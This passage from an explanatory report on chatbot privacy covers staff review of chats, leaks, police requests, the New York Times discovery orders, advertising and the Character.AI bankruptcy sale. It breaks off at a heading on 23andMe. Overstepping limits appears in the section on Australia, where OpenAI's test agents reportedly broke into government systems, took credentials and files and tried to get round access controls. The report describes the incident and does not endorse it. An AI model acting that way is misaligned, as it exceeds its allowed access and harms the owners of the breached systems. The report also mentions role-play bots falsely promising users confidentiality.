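Safety reviewers and quality raters read chats as part of their job, and many raters work for outside contractors. Outsiders know what they see mainly from workers who talk to journalists. In August 2025, contractors who rated Meta's chatbot told Business Insider that real users' conversations had contained names, phone numbers, email addresses and selfies. Meta replied that it limits the personal information contractors see. Instructions to leave out personal material, like those the Canadian regulators found at OpenAI, do not stop contractors from seeing it, because a contractor has to read Dana's message before deciding that it is too personal to use.

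Deleting a chat may not remove it once a company's reviewer has read it. Mireshghallah and Li point out that when people delete their Gemini activity, Google keeps conversations that its reviewers have read or annotated. Outsiders can check very little of this. Jennifer King, who led the Stanford study of company policies, told ABC News that there is "very little transparency" about what companies remove from chats before training (*AI chatbots and privacy*, 2026).

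Providers do not appear to publish how many chats people read. As an invented example, suppose a company has 500 million users who average 100 chats a year, and employs 1,000 reviewers who each read 200 chats a day for 250 days a year. The reviewers would read 50 million chats, or one in 1,000, and a typical user would have about a 10% chance of having at least one chat read that year. A small team can therefore read chats from a large share of users. Of all the fears, being read by company staff is probably the most likely to come true. For most people the harm is slight, because the reader is a stranger who sees only one conversation.

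An employee who looks up an ex-partner's chats would do far more harm. No such case at a chatbot provider appears to have become public, but the public seldom learns of snooping by staff unless a whistleblower or, as at Ring, a regulator reveals it.

### What OpenAI's agents took in Australia

In June 2026, OpenAI's models entered four Australian government websites without permission and reached data that nobody had given the company (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). OpenAI was training the models to act as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and can use the web.

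The most serious case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. An internal test model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products had to find how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. When it could not find the figures, it broke into the Medicare statistics service, ran commands, took internal files and login credentials, and left its own files there. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model used login details embedded in a public crime map to retrieve system settings and logs. Agents also used an exposed key to download survey totals from Victoria's health department. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, they tried to get around the access controls, though what they downloaded seems to have been public.

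OpenAI said that its agents took no records about individual patients or crimes. None of the material came from chatbot users, so the incident is not evidence that chat logs leak. It does give some support to a rarely mentioned fear, that a provider's systems might reach the records of people who have never used a chatbot. The same model might have taken medical files if it had been looking for a fact in a poorly protected patient database.

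OpenAI learned what had happened only in mid-August, when it reviewed old training runs because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Without that review, the Australian government might still not know. OpenAI told two of the agencies on 10 September and the last on 24 September, about three months after the event, and later conceded that it should have warned them sooner.

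### Counting the known cases

Three of the incidents have usable counts of exposed chats: nearly 100,000 from ChatGPT, over 370,000 from Grok and over 144,000 from 302.ai, or about 614,000 in all. That is roughly 150,000 a year over the four years since ChatGPT's launch. If all chatbots together have 500 million users, a low figure for 2026, and every exposed chat belonged to a different person, then about one user in 3,300 had a chat exposed in an average year.

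Most of those chats were probably harmless. Among the donated conversations that Zaman and Hoque studied, 3.6% carried a high or extreme privacy risk. If the exposed chats were similar, about 22,000 of them carried that much risk, affecting one user in 90,000 a year. The true share may be lower, since people seldom share their most sensitive chats, or higher, since the 144,000 logs from 302.ai all reportedly contained personal information. People who never share chats and avoid little-known apps face a much smaller risk than average.

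Known harm is even rarer. Published accounts of these incidents do not appear to identify anyone who lost money or a job because of them. Thieves did use the secrets they stole from Moore's three providers, but those were fakes he had planted.

These figures are minimums. They leave out incidents with no usable count, including DeepSeek, Meta's feed and the trackers. Outsiders discovered most cases, often within minutes of looking, and nobody knows how many open databases they never looked at. The three companies in Moore's experiment did not know that attackers were reading their customers' prompts, so they could not have reported it. Victims often cannot trace a harm to a chat.

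The averages are also a poor guide to the risk of a large, rare theft. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have offered chatbots for a combined total of about 11 years without any public sign that thieves copied one of their main stores of chats. Even if every such theft would have become public, a record that short is compatible with a yearly chance of theft as high as about one in five per company. The true chance is probably far lower, but even if it were one in 200, the expected number of people exposed at a company with 500 million users would be 2.5 million a year, about 16 times as many as in all the counted incidents.

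## Police requests, court orders and reports to the authorities

Even a provider that keeps every hacker out may have to hand over chats to the police or to the other side in a lawsuit, and providers sometimes contact the police themselves. Companies publish counts of some of these disclosures, so outsiders can estimate the risk of disclosure far better than the risk of snooping by staff.

### How often governments ask

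Non-content requests are for account details such as a name, email address and payment record, while content requests are for what the user typed or uploaded and what the chatbot replied. OpenAI (2026) tells American officials that it releases account details only in response to a subpoena, court order or similar demand, and content only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. Microsoft applies the same rule. Officials can often issue a subpoena themselves, but a judge grants a warrant only after the police show good reason to expect evidence of a crime.

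OpenAI makes an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. It promises to tell users before disclosing their data, unless the law forbids it or notice could be dangerous or counterproductive. Officials can also have the company preserve an account's data for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they obtain a warrant, and any chats the user deletes after that begins will still be in the preserved data.

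The table shows the requests OpenAI has reported since the start of 2024, except those for the first half of 2025. The latest figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

| Half-year | Non-content | Content | Emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | 29 | 8 | 0 | 37 |
| July to December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 71 |
| July to December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 309 |
| January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |

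In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data from 392 accounts, 84 of them in response to requests for content. It complied with 62 of the 75 content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests, so it does refuse some officials.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Based on that figure, governments obtained data on about one user in two million over the six months, and content on about one in 9.5 million. These counts exclude demands under US national security law, which companies may report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported a range of 0 to 249 accounts. Adding 249 accounts would raise the rate for data to about one user in 1.2 million. In an average year, a user has been roughly 300 times more likely to have a chat exposed through a public link or a poorly secured app.

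However, requests per user rose a little less than fourfold between late 2024 and early 2026. Total requests grew elevenfold, while ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled, from about 300 million to about 900 million. If requests grew elevenfold again by late 2027 and the number of users stayed the same, governments would obtain data on about one user in 80,000 every six months.

Anthropic received no government requests in the first half of 2025, then 20 non-content requests and two content requests in the second half. It provided data in response to seven of the non-content requests and both content requests. Google, which holds people's emails and searches, has in recent years reported more than 200,000 government requests in a single half-year, over 250 times OpenAI's latest total. Police could request data from chatbot companies far more often than they do now, and may well do so as they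 learn what the logs contain.

Police do not pick accounts at random, so the average is a poor guide to the risk for someone they already suspect. It also doesn't measure whether the user would think the suspicion fair. In 2022, police in Nebraska used a warrant to obtain Facebook messages in which a mother and her teenage daughter discussed abortion pills, and courts later sent both to jail. The request was lawful, but many people would still call it misuse. A person who asks a chatbot about ending a pregnancy, or about working without a visa, has more reason to worry about the police than Dana does.

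The published counts also leave out chats that police obtain without going through the company. In 2025, officers in Springfield, Missouri, who were investigating damage to a row of parked cars, searched a student's phone and found a ChatGPT conversation in which he seemed to admit to it. OpenAI had no part in the search, so it does not appear in the company's figures. Police can therefore get chats from a user's phone as well as from OpenAI's servers.

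### A warrant that started from the prompts

In October 2025, Forbes reported on the first publicly known warrant for ChatGPT prompts, based on court papers from Maine. An undercover agent from the Department of Homeland Security was chatting with the suspected administrator of a network of child abuse websites. The suspect mentioned using ChatGPT and pasted in a few harmless exchanges, one of which imagined Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. The agents asked OpenAI to identify whoever had typed those prompts and to hand over the account's other conversations, and OpenAI provided a spreadsheet of data. The agents had probably already identified the suspect from what he had told them about his work and his life in Germany.

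Officials had obtained content from OpenAI before, and the company complied with six content requests in the first half of 2024 alone. This warrant was unusual because police normally name a suspect and ask for that person's records, but here they had the words and wanted to identify who wrote them.

That method is harmless when the words are as distinctive as a Sherlock Holmes crossover, but more troubling when many innocent people might have typed them. Police in Denver asked Google who had searched for the address of a house where an arsonist had killed five people in 2020. Colorado's highest court later let prosecutors use the results because the officers had acted in good faith. Police could similarly ask a chatbot company to identify everyone who had inquired about passing a drug test, and Dana would be on the list. OpenAI's 2026 rules require an official to supply enough information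 to identify the account unambiguously, which should rule out such a broad request. But that is company policy, and a judge could overrule it.

### The New York Times and other people's chats

One lawsuit has given outsiders far more chats than all the government requests that OpenAI has reported. The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles to train their models, and other publishers followed. To find out how often ChatGPT repeats their articles to users, the publishers asked for chat logs in discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence.

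The plaintiffs learned that OpenAI was still deleting chats. In January 2025 they asked the court to stop it, but the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to issue a blanket order. OpenAI then would not say whether it would keep chats that users had marked for deletion. On 13 May, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed the company to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

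The order covered OpenAI's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most API customers, but not its Enterprise and Edu plans or customers with zero data retention, according to the company's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege* reports that OpenAI told its users about the order on 5 June, about three weeks after it was issued. In those weeks, people who used temporary chats had no notice from the company that it was keeping those chats.

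OpenAI called the order a vast overreach based on speculation. The publishers suspected that people who use ChatGPT to read paywalled articles are especially likely to delete their chats, and so remove the most important evidence. In June the district judge, Sidney Stein, left the order in place. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

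The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under a compromise that the court approved in October. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* that OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside and continue preserving data from certain listed accounts. The deal excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. A chat about lithium that an American deleted in July 2025 could therefore still be in OpenAI's legal archive, but one deleted by a German would not be. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could open the archive and that it would not give the archive to the Times.

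The publishers obtained a different set of chats. They first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and settled for 20 million, which they chose from a list OpenAI had given them. The sample was random, covered December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI de-identified the chats, and the two sides then disagreed over whether the publishers should receive all 20 million or only those that a keyword search linked to their articles. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all of them.

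In its objection, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that, by the publishers' own estimate, between 0.001% and 0.006% of the chats might be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. It cited a case about the weight-loss app Noom, in which a judge made the plaintiffs use search terms because 2,500 users' chats with their coaches contained so much irrelevant personal material, and a ruling against handing over irrelevant wiretapped calls. To show that removing names does not always hide people's identities, it also reminded the court that Times reporters had identified one of AOL's anonymous searchers.

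Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* lists the three safeguards that persuaded him: the limit of 20 million logs, the de-identification, and a protective order restricting what the parties may do with the evidence. He thought the wiretap ruling was a poor comparison because people whose calls the government records haven't agreed to it, whereas ChatGPT's users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI.

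OpenAI was right that nearly all the chats had nothing to do with newspapers, but irrelevant chats can still be needed as evidence, because measuring how rarely ChatGPT copies articles requires counting the times it does not. OpenAI has since used the sample this way. In October 2026 it told the court that its expert had found 24 cases of word-for-word copying in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). A neutral expert could have done the counting and reported only the totals, which would have met both sides' needs with less intrusion on users' privacy.

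Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing copyrighted text. Most of these seem to come from a collection that OpenAI had assembled for its own tests, which held 78 million de-identified chats by June 2023, according to a July 2026 motion by the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026). Deleting a chat does not remove a de-identified copy, so the collection may include early conversations that people thought they had erased.

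In the same motion, the publishers ask the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that the company kept deleting logs despite the preservation order and had to replace more than a million of the chats chosen for the sample because they were gone. They also complain that it first delivered the sample with 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per chat. Wang called that version unusable, and OpenAI supplied a cleaner one in January. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) report in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* that OpenAI calls the allegations "blatantly false" and accuses the Times of trying to invade the privacy of people who have nothing to do with the case. After receiving the motion, Wang told the two sides to agree on a timetable for their arguments, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026).

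The publishers' complaint is odd from a user's point of view because it accuses OpenAI of doing what its customers had asked. It is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement to those customers in 2025 that it was storing the chats in a secure system because the law required it. If the publishers are right, OpenAI protected some users' privacy by disobeying a judge, and users should not count on that kind of protection.

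As of 2 November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on their copyright claims, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. A California court similarly ordered Anthropic to give music publishers a sample of five million prompts and replies. By OpenAI's account, Anthropic had offered to produce the full sample.

Suppose ChatGPT's users held 20 billion conversations in the two years the sample covers. The publishers would then have received one in 1,000, and someone with 75 chats, the median among the donors in Zaman and Hoque's study, would have about a 7% chance of having at least one in the sample. The sample would therefore cover far more than 392 accounts. The harm to each person is small, though, because the readers are lawyers and experts looking for newspaper articles, most of them have no interest in who Dana is,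 and no leak from the sample appears to have become public. The danger would grow if lawyers for an insurer or an employer obtained a similar sample in another case.

### Whether a chat is privileged

Courts generally cannot force anyone to reveal privileged conversations. In American law, these include confidential conversations with a lawyer to get legal advice and, in federal courts, sessions with a psychotherapist. In June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the preservation order, Altman called for a similar "AI privilege", which American courts do not recognise.

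The leading decision is *United States v. Heppner*, from February 2026. Federal prosecutors had charged Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, with defrauding investors. After learning that he was under investigation, Heppner used Claude to work out possible defences and then passed the results to his lawyers. FBI agents seized about 30 of these documents. His lawyers argued that they were privileged, but Judge Jed Rakoff, in New York, ruled that they were not.

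Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner could not have expected the chats to be confidential. Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collects what they type, may train on it and may disclose it to others, including government authorities. Rakoff also drew on Stein's remark about chats that users voluntarily disclose. The work-product doctrine, a separate rule that protects material prepared for a lawsuit, did not help Heppner because no lawyer had told him to use Claude. The documents also did not become privileged when he later gave them to his lawyers.

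Under this reasoning, a clause that allows disclosure may cause users to lose a legal protection even if the provider never uses the clause. The argument did not depend on anyone at Anthropic reading Heppner's chats or training on them. People worried about misuse can fairly count this as a harm that follows from the wording alone, though it matters only to those who end up in court.

The ruling might have been different if Heppner had used a service under a business contract that promised confidentiality, instead of a consumer service. Rakoff also suggested that the outcome could have changed if Heppner's lawyers had directed the work. In the same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment case. The employer wanted records of how the plaintiff, who had no lawyer, had used ChatGPT to prepare the case. The judge refused,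 describing such programs as "tools, not persons". On that view, typing one's legal strategy into ChatGPT does not reveal it to the opposing side, so it remains protected work product. The two decisions are compatible, since a person without a lawyer does the lawyer's job, but they rest on different ideas of what a chatbot is.

Police may still need a warrant to read chats, even though the chats are not privileged. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant for the contents of emails stored by a provider, although the sender has in a sense handed them to a company. Chat logs look much like email in this respect. But Stein's phrase about voluntary disclosure resembles an older argument that people lose constitutional protection for information they give to a company. If judges applied that argument to chats in criminal cases, OpenAI's insistence on a warrant would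 rest more on its own policy than on the Constitution.

Most people's chats are more likely to be disclosed in a private lawsuit than through a police request. Suppose Dana fails the drug test, loses the job and sues Halloway Foods for discrimination. The company's lawyers could ask Dana directly for every chat about the lithium, and a judge would probably order Dana to produce them if they were relevant. Dana's sessions with the psychiatrist might at least be protected, although suing over one's own mental health can waive that protection. A user who deleted chats after a dispute began to avoid handing them over could face penalties for destroying evidence.

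The other side in a divorce may also seek chats from the provider. OpenAI (2026) accepts civil subpoenas issued by or through a California court. It promises to notify the user first where it can, and says it may refuse if the person asking has not tried hard enough to get the chats from the user. It may also be unable to find an account from a name or phone number alone. These obstacles would stop many casual attempts by an angry spouse, but not a determined spouse with a lawyer. Apple reports requests from private parties in the United States, but OpenAI's counts of government requests exclude these civil demands, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how often chats turn up in divorces.

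### Reports that nobody asked for

OpenAI's largest flow of information to the authorities is the reports it sends on its own initiative. In the first half of 2026 it made 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual abuse material or child endangerment to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. That is about 160 times the number of government requests. A report may contain information about the user as well as the material, and the centre passes reports on to the police, according to OpenAI. American law requires companies to report such material once they know of it, but not to search for it.

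Even if every report had concerned a different person, the people reported would amount to about one in 7,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million users, and the true share is smaller because several reports can concern one user. Few people would object to the police hearing about child abuse, and the fear here is of being reported by mistake. In 2021, a San Francisco father photographed his small son's infected groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture as abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google did not give the account back. The same thing could happen with chatbots, since parents now show them pictures of rashes. OpenAI's totals do not show how many reports turned out to be wrong.

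OpenAI also reports users whom it thinks might hurt someone. In October, the company announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but it didn't say which countries were involved, how many people the police arrested or whether the number was rising (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That is about 67 referrals a month, compared with about 24 content requests a month from governments in the first half of the year. So a user's violent talk is now considerably more likely to reach the police because OpenAI sent it than because an officer requested it with a warrant.

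One of the referrals that OpenAI cites as a success concerned a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. Investigators accuse him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before a judge released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer says he is innocent and complains that OpenAI passed on his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators would have had trouble telling a plan from a role-play or from an argument that the chatbot had encouraged.

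A few months earlier, people had condemned OpenAI for not reporting a user to the police. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account the previous June, after its systems flagged conversations about gun violence. Staff had discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that some had wanted to. The company decided against it because it saw no credible and imminent plan, and contacted the police only after the shooting. Canadian ministers summoned the company's representatives, Altman apologised to the town, and families of victims sued.

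The decision may look worse in hindsight than it was, since nobody has published how many other accounts looked just as alarming in June 2025 and led to nothing. It is also unclear whether a referral would have prevented the attack, because the police already knew the killer from earlier visits to the family home, some of them over mental health. Still, OpenAI had read the chats and found them serious enough to ban the account, but told nobody who could act. In April it described looser criteria, under which it may contact the police even if a user has not named a target, a method and a time.

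Looser criteria will catch more real threats, but also more people who were venting, writing fiction or unwell. If 900 of ChatGPT's 900 million users were planning an attack this year, and screening caught nine in ten of them while wrongly flagging one harmless user in 100,000, the police would receive the names of 810 dangerous users and 9,000 harmless ones. About eleven in twelve of the people referred would be harmless. OpenAI actually makes far fewer referrals, about 800 a year if the third quarter is typical. It probably still sets a high bar, and at that rate a random user's yearly chance of being referred is about one in a million.

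Most people could ignore a risk that small, but the people it concerns most may not. Someone who wants to tell a chatbot about violent thoughts, perhaps because telling a person feels impossible, now has a reason to say nothing. Therapists have long faced a similar conflict, because many American states give them a duty to warn potential victims. But a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge the danger, whereas OpenAI's reviewers have only the text.

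OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027. It has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data", but has not committed to publishing referrals by country or saying how many led to charges. Without a count of the people whom the police visited and cleared, no one will be able to show whether OpenAI reports too much or too little.

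## Advertising, and the sale of chats in a bankruptcy

Providers can also make money from chats. A company might show an advert that suits the conversation, build a profile of a user from many conversations to target adverts, or sell the chats to another company. People tend to call all of this "selling my data", but the consequences differ a great deal. An advert for prams beside a chat about prams reveals nothing to the pram company unless the user clicks. Profiling can let something typed once influence what a person sees for months, and a sale gives another company the chats themselves.

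### How adverts get into a chatbot

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on the Free and Go plans. Labelled adverts appear below the chatbot's reply. The company said it would match them to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the adverts the user had responded to before, so the targeting relied on user profiles from the start. Users can switch off personalisation and delete the data behind it, but they still see adverts. To avoid adverts, they can pay for a more expensive plan. At the start of the test, they could also stay on the Free plan without adverts if they accepted fewer messages a day.

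Meta uses chats more widely. Since December 2025 it has used people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant to choose the posts and adverts they see on Facebook and Instagram. It left out the European Union, the UK and South Korea at launch. Meta's example was a person who chats about hiking and later sees adverts for boots. Users can ask to see fewer adverts on a given subject, but when Meta announced the change, it offered no setting to stop it using their AI chats this way.

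Google places adverts in the AI-written answers of its search engine. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, said Google had no plans for adverts in the Gemini app. The following month Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of adverts, though either company could change its position.

OpenAI said it would not place adverts near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to choose adverts. Under these rules, the lithium in Dana's message is off limits at both companies, and so is the union post at Meta. Neither list clearly covers the twins or the fear of losing the job, though these details would be useful to advertisers such as pram shops and high-interest lenders.

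Which chats are kept free of adverts depends largely on how the software defines "health". In Zaman and Hoque's data, about twelve times as many conversations included a personal health detail as disclosed something stigmatised, so a company that excluded only the stigmatised subjects would still put adverts beside most chats about health.

### What advertisers learn

OpenAI says advertisers receive totals, such as how many people saw or clicked on an advert, and never chats, memories or names. Totals can still reveal private facts about individuals. In 2010 the computer scientist Aleksandra Korolova targeted Facebook adverts so narrowly that only one person matched the criteria, then added a private trait such as sexual orientation. If Facebook reported a view, the person had the trait. Facebook changed its system after she told the company about the problem. Whether anyone could do the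 same with a chatbot depends on how narrowly advertisers can target adverts and how small a group the company will report on.

An advertiser learns more when a user clicks on an advert. If a shop pays for adverts beside chats about twins, and Dana clicks on one and buys a pram, the shop has Dana's name and address and can infer that Dana was probably chatting about twins.

Outsiders can test some of the companies' promises by opening new accounts, discussing one subject on each and recording which adverts follow. These tests don't show the profile or how long the company keeps it. Bekos and colleagues tested ordinary web trackers, but their work is relevant here because trackers received chat titles from half of the 42 sites. A promise not to share conversations with advertisers therefore protects users little if it doesn't cover trackers.

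An advert can also do harm without any leak, if it exploits what the company knows about the user. In a 2024 experiment, Brian Jay Tang and colleagues had 179 people use chatbots, some of which worked product recommendations into their answers. Participants had trouble spotting the adverts and rated the answers with unlabelled adverts more highly. Once the researchers told them about the adverts, they found the practice manipulative. These results give users a reason to care whether OpenAI keeps its promise that adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers.

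Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI as the adverts began, expected the first version to follow the company's principles but worried that an advertising business would create strong incentives to override them later. Facebook's history and the speed at which providers rewrite their policies give this some support. Her worry is still a forecast, and no public evidence shows that OpenAI has given an advertiser anyone's chats.

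State officials can demand the internal documents that would help settle this, and in June 2026 a coalition of them sent OpenAI a sweeping subpoena over the safety of ChatGPT's users, according to Euronews' *Multiple US states subpoena OpenAI over ChatGPT user safety amid IPO push* (2026). If the answers cover adverts and conversations about health, they could show how well the exclusions work. The subpoena is a demand for information, not evidence that OpenAI did anything wrong.

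Sceptics reasonably argue that a provider that earns money from targeted adverts has good reason not to sell its users' chats, because a rival who bought a copy could target adverts just as well. The argument fails if the provider goes bankrupt, because its creditors will want everything it owns to be sold.

### Character.AI goes bankrupt

Character Technologies, founded by former Google employees, ran Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Investors once valued the company at over $1 billion. By October 2026 the service had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it, according to a Justice Department filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). At least seven families had sued the company, alleging that its chatbots contributed to a suicide or to serious mental harm. In 2025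 the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats.

It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a company keep operating under a judge's supervision while it deals with its debts. Section 363 lets it sell what it owns "free and clear", so the buyer does not take on most of the old debts and claims. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology, which left the app, the brand, the models and the users' accounts for another buyer.

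More than 21 million of the accounts were American, and more than 2.1 million of those belonged to registered minors. These figures come from the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), which describes an objection by the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia. Some of the chats were sexually explicit. In others, people discussed self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts with characters that posed as therapists and doctors. The company linked each chat to a profile and an IP address, and gave risk scores to users it flagged.

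One person can open several accounts, and many accounts are unused. If only 12 million people worldwide were active, at least nine million of the American accounts were probably dormant. Their owners are the least likely to have seen a notice about the sale and may have forgotten what they typed.

### Promises of confidentiality

Users who asked a Character.AI chatbot whether their conversations were private could get a reassuring answer. The Justice Department quoted one reply: "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay." Consumer groups that tested a therapist character got a similar promise, according to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026). A language model playing a therapist produces what a therapist would probably say, and therapists promise confidentiality. The model had no control over the company's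 database, but a distressed user could easily mistake its answer for a promise from the company.

The company's written policy was harder to interpret. In it, the company told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but also that it could transfer their data if somebody bought the company. The US Trustee, the office of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous". The promise also covers only sales for money, while California's privacy law counts an exchange for anything of value as a sale.

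The wording matters because bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data if the privacy policy in force on the day a company files prohibits its transfer. The company can then sell the data only in a way that respects the policy, or with a judge's approval after the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court. These restrictions don't apply if the policy allows the transfer. Congress added the rule in 2005, a few years after the bankrupt online toy shop Toysmart tried to sell a customer list that included children's names and birthdays, despite promising never to share it. A subsidiary of Disney, which owned most of Toysmart, eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

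Character Technologies updated its policy on 1 July 2026, while it was looking for a buyer. The US Trustee wanted the earlier versions on record to see whether they mentioned a sale and how the company had told users about changes. If the July update added the clause about transfers, the company gave itself permission three months before needing it. If the clause was much older, then although very few people choose a chatbot based on such terms, users at least had a chance to read it.

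The company argued that its policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not insist. The court later ordered a review, according to a release from North Carolina's attorney general that Bot Mutiny covered in *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). On 18 November the US Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson to carry out the review.

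### The anonymous buyer

On 14 November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm registered in Delaware the day before, as the opening bidder, whose offer would set the minimum price at the auction. The firm offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. The purchase included Character.AI's accounts with advertising networks (Rijo, *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs*, 2026). The Consumer Federation of America warned the judge that advertising firms and data brokers could exploit the chats (Rijo, *What the therapist bot heard*, 2026).

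Both sides signed a contract two days later, and Rijo (2026) described its terms in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. Character Technologies made promises about user consent and age checks, but these would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer committed to no privacy rules after that. The deal also depended on a court order that would move the data without fresh consent and protect the buyer from claims over past chats. In October the states had listed nine conditions for any buyer, and the company's template contract contained none of them, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026).

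The 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the terms. They complained that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could pass the chats to a new owner without telling anyone. They also pointed out that federal law forbids companies from sharing the personal information of children under 13 without a parent's verified permission.

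A buyer can have legal duties that its contract doesn't mention. The law firm Spencer Fane advises that a bankruptcy sale may not override European or Californian privacy law, and that a buyer may still face enforcement action if the data was illegally collected or transferred. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, told Smalley before the contract existed that the old policy would bind a buyer until users agreed to a change, which some might do in return for an incentive. But many American states have no general privacy law, and users there would depend heavily on what the judge wrote into the sale order.

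Shannon accepted Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder in late November, on condition that the company reveal its backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026).

### What the auction changed

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration", according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash came to $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.ai also announced that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

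When the company made its announcement on 2 December, the judge still had to approve the sale at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December. The company hoped to complete the transfer around the end of the month.

The company denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said the chats would move with the platform so that people could keep using their accounts and characters. That is a reasonable description of the deal, because many users would be upset to lose a character they had talked to for years, and a buyer who wanted only a database would hardly need the app. The bid, which also covers the brand, the models and the app, works out at about $1.70 for each adult American account, so the buyer can't have put a high value on the average person's chats. But nothing in the November contract would stop the new owner from also using the chats for adverts or training.

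Leaving out the under-18 accounts protects fewer children than it seems to, because the company can exclude only users it knows or believes to be minors, and some children give a false age. A person who confided in a chatbot at 15 and has since turned 18 may now count as an adult. The buyer also gets the models, and excluding the chats does not remove anything the models learned from them. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that the company used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its models, and Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built them. The extraction experiments suggest that a stranger has little chance of recovering a particular child's words from those models. The stronger objection to selling the models is that the company would profit from data it may have had no right to use.

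The exclusion does show that privacy conditions don't necessarily ruin a sale. The cash alone was about two and a half times the opening offer, even though the buyer would get about two million fewer accounts.

### What happened to 23andMe

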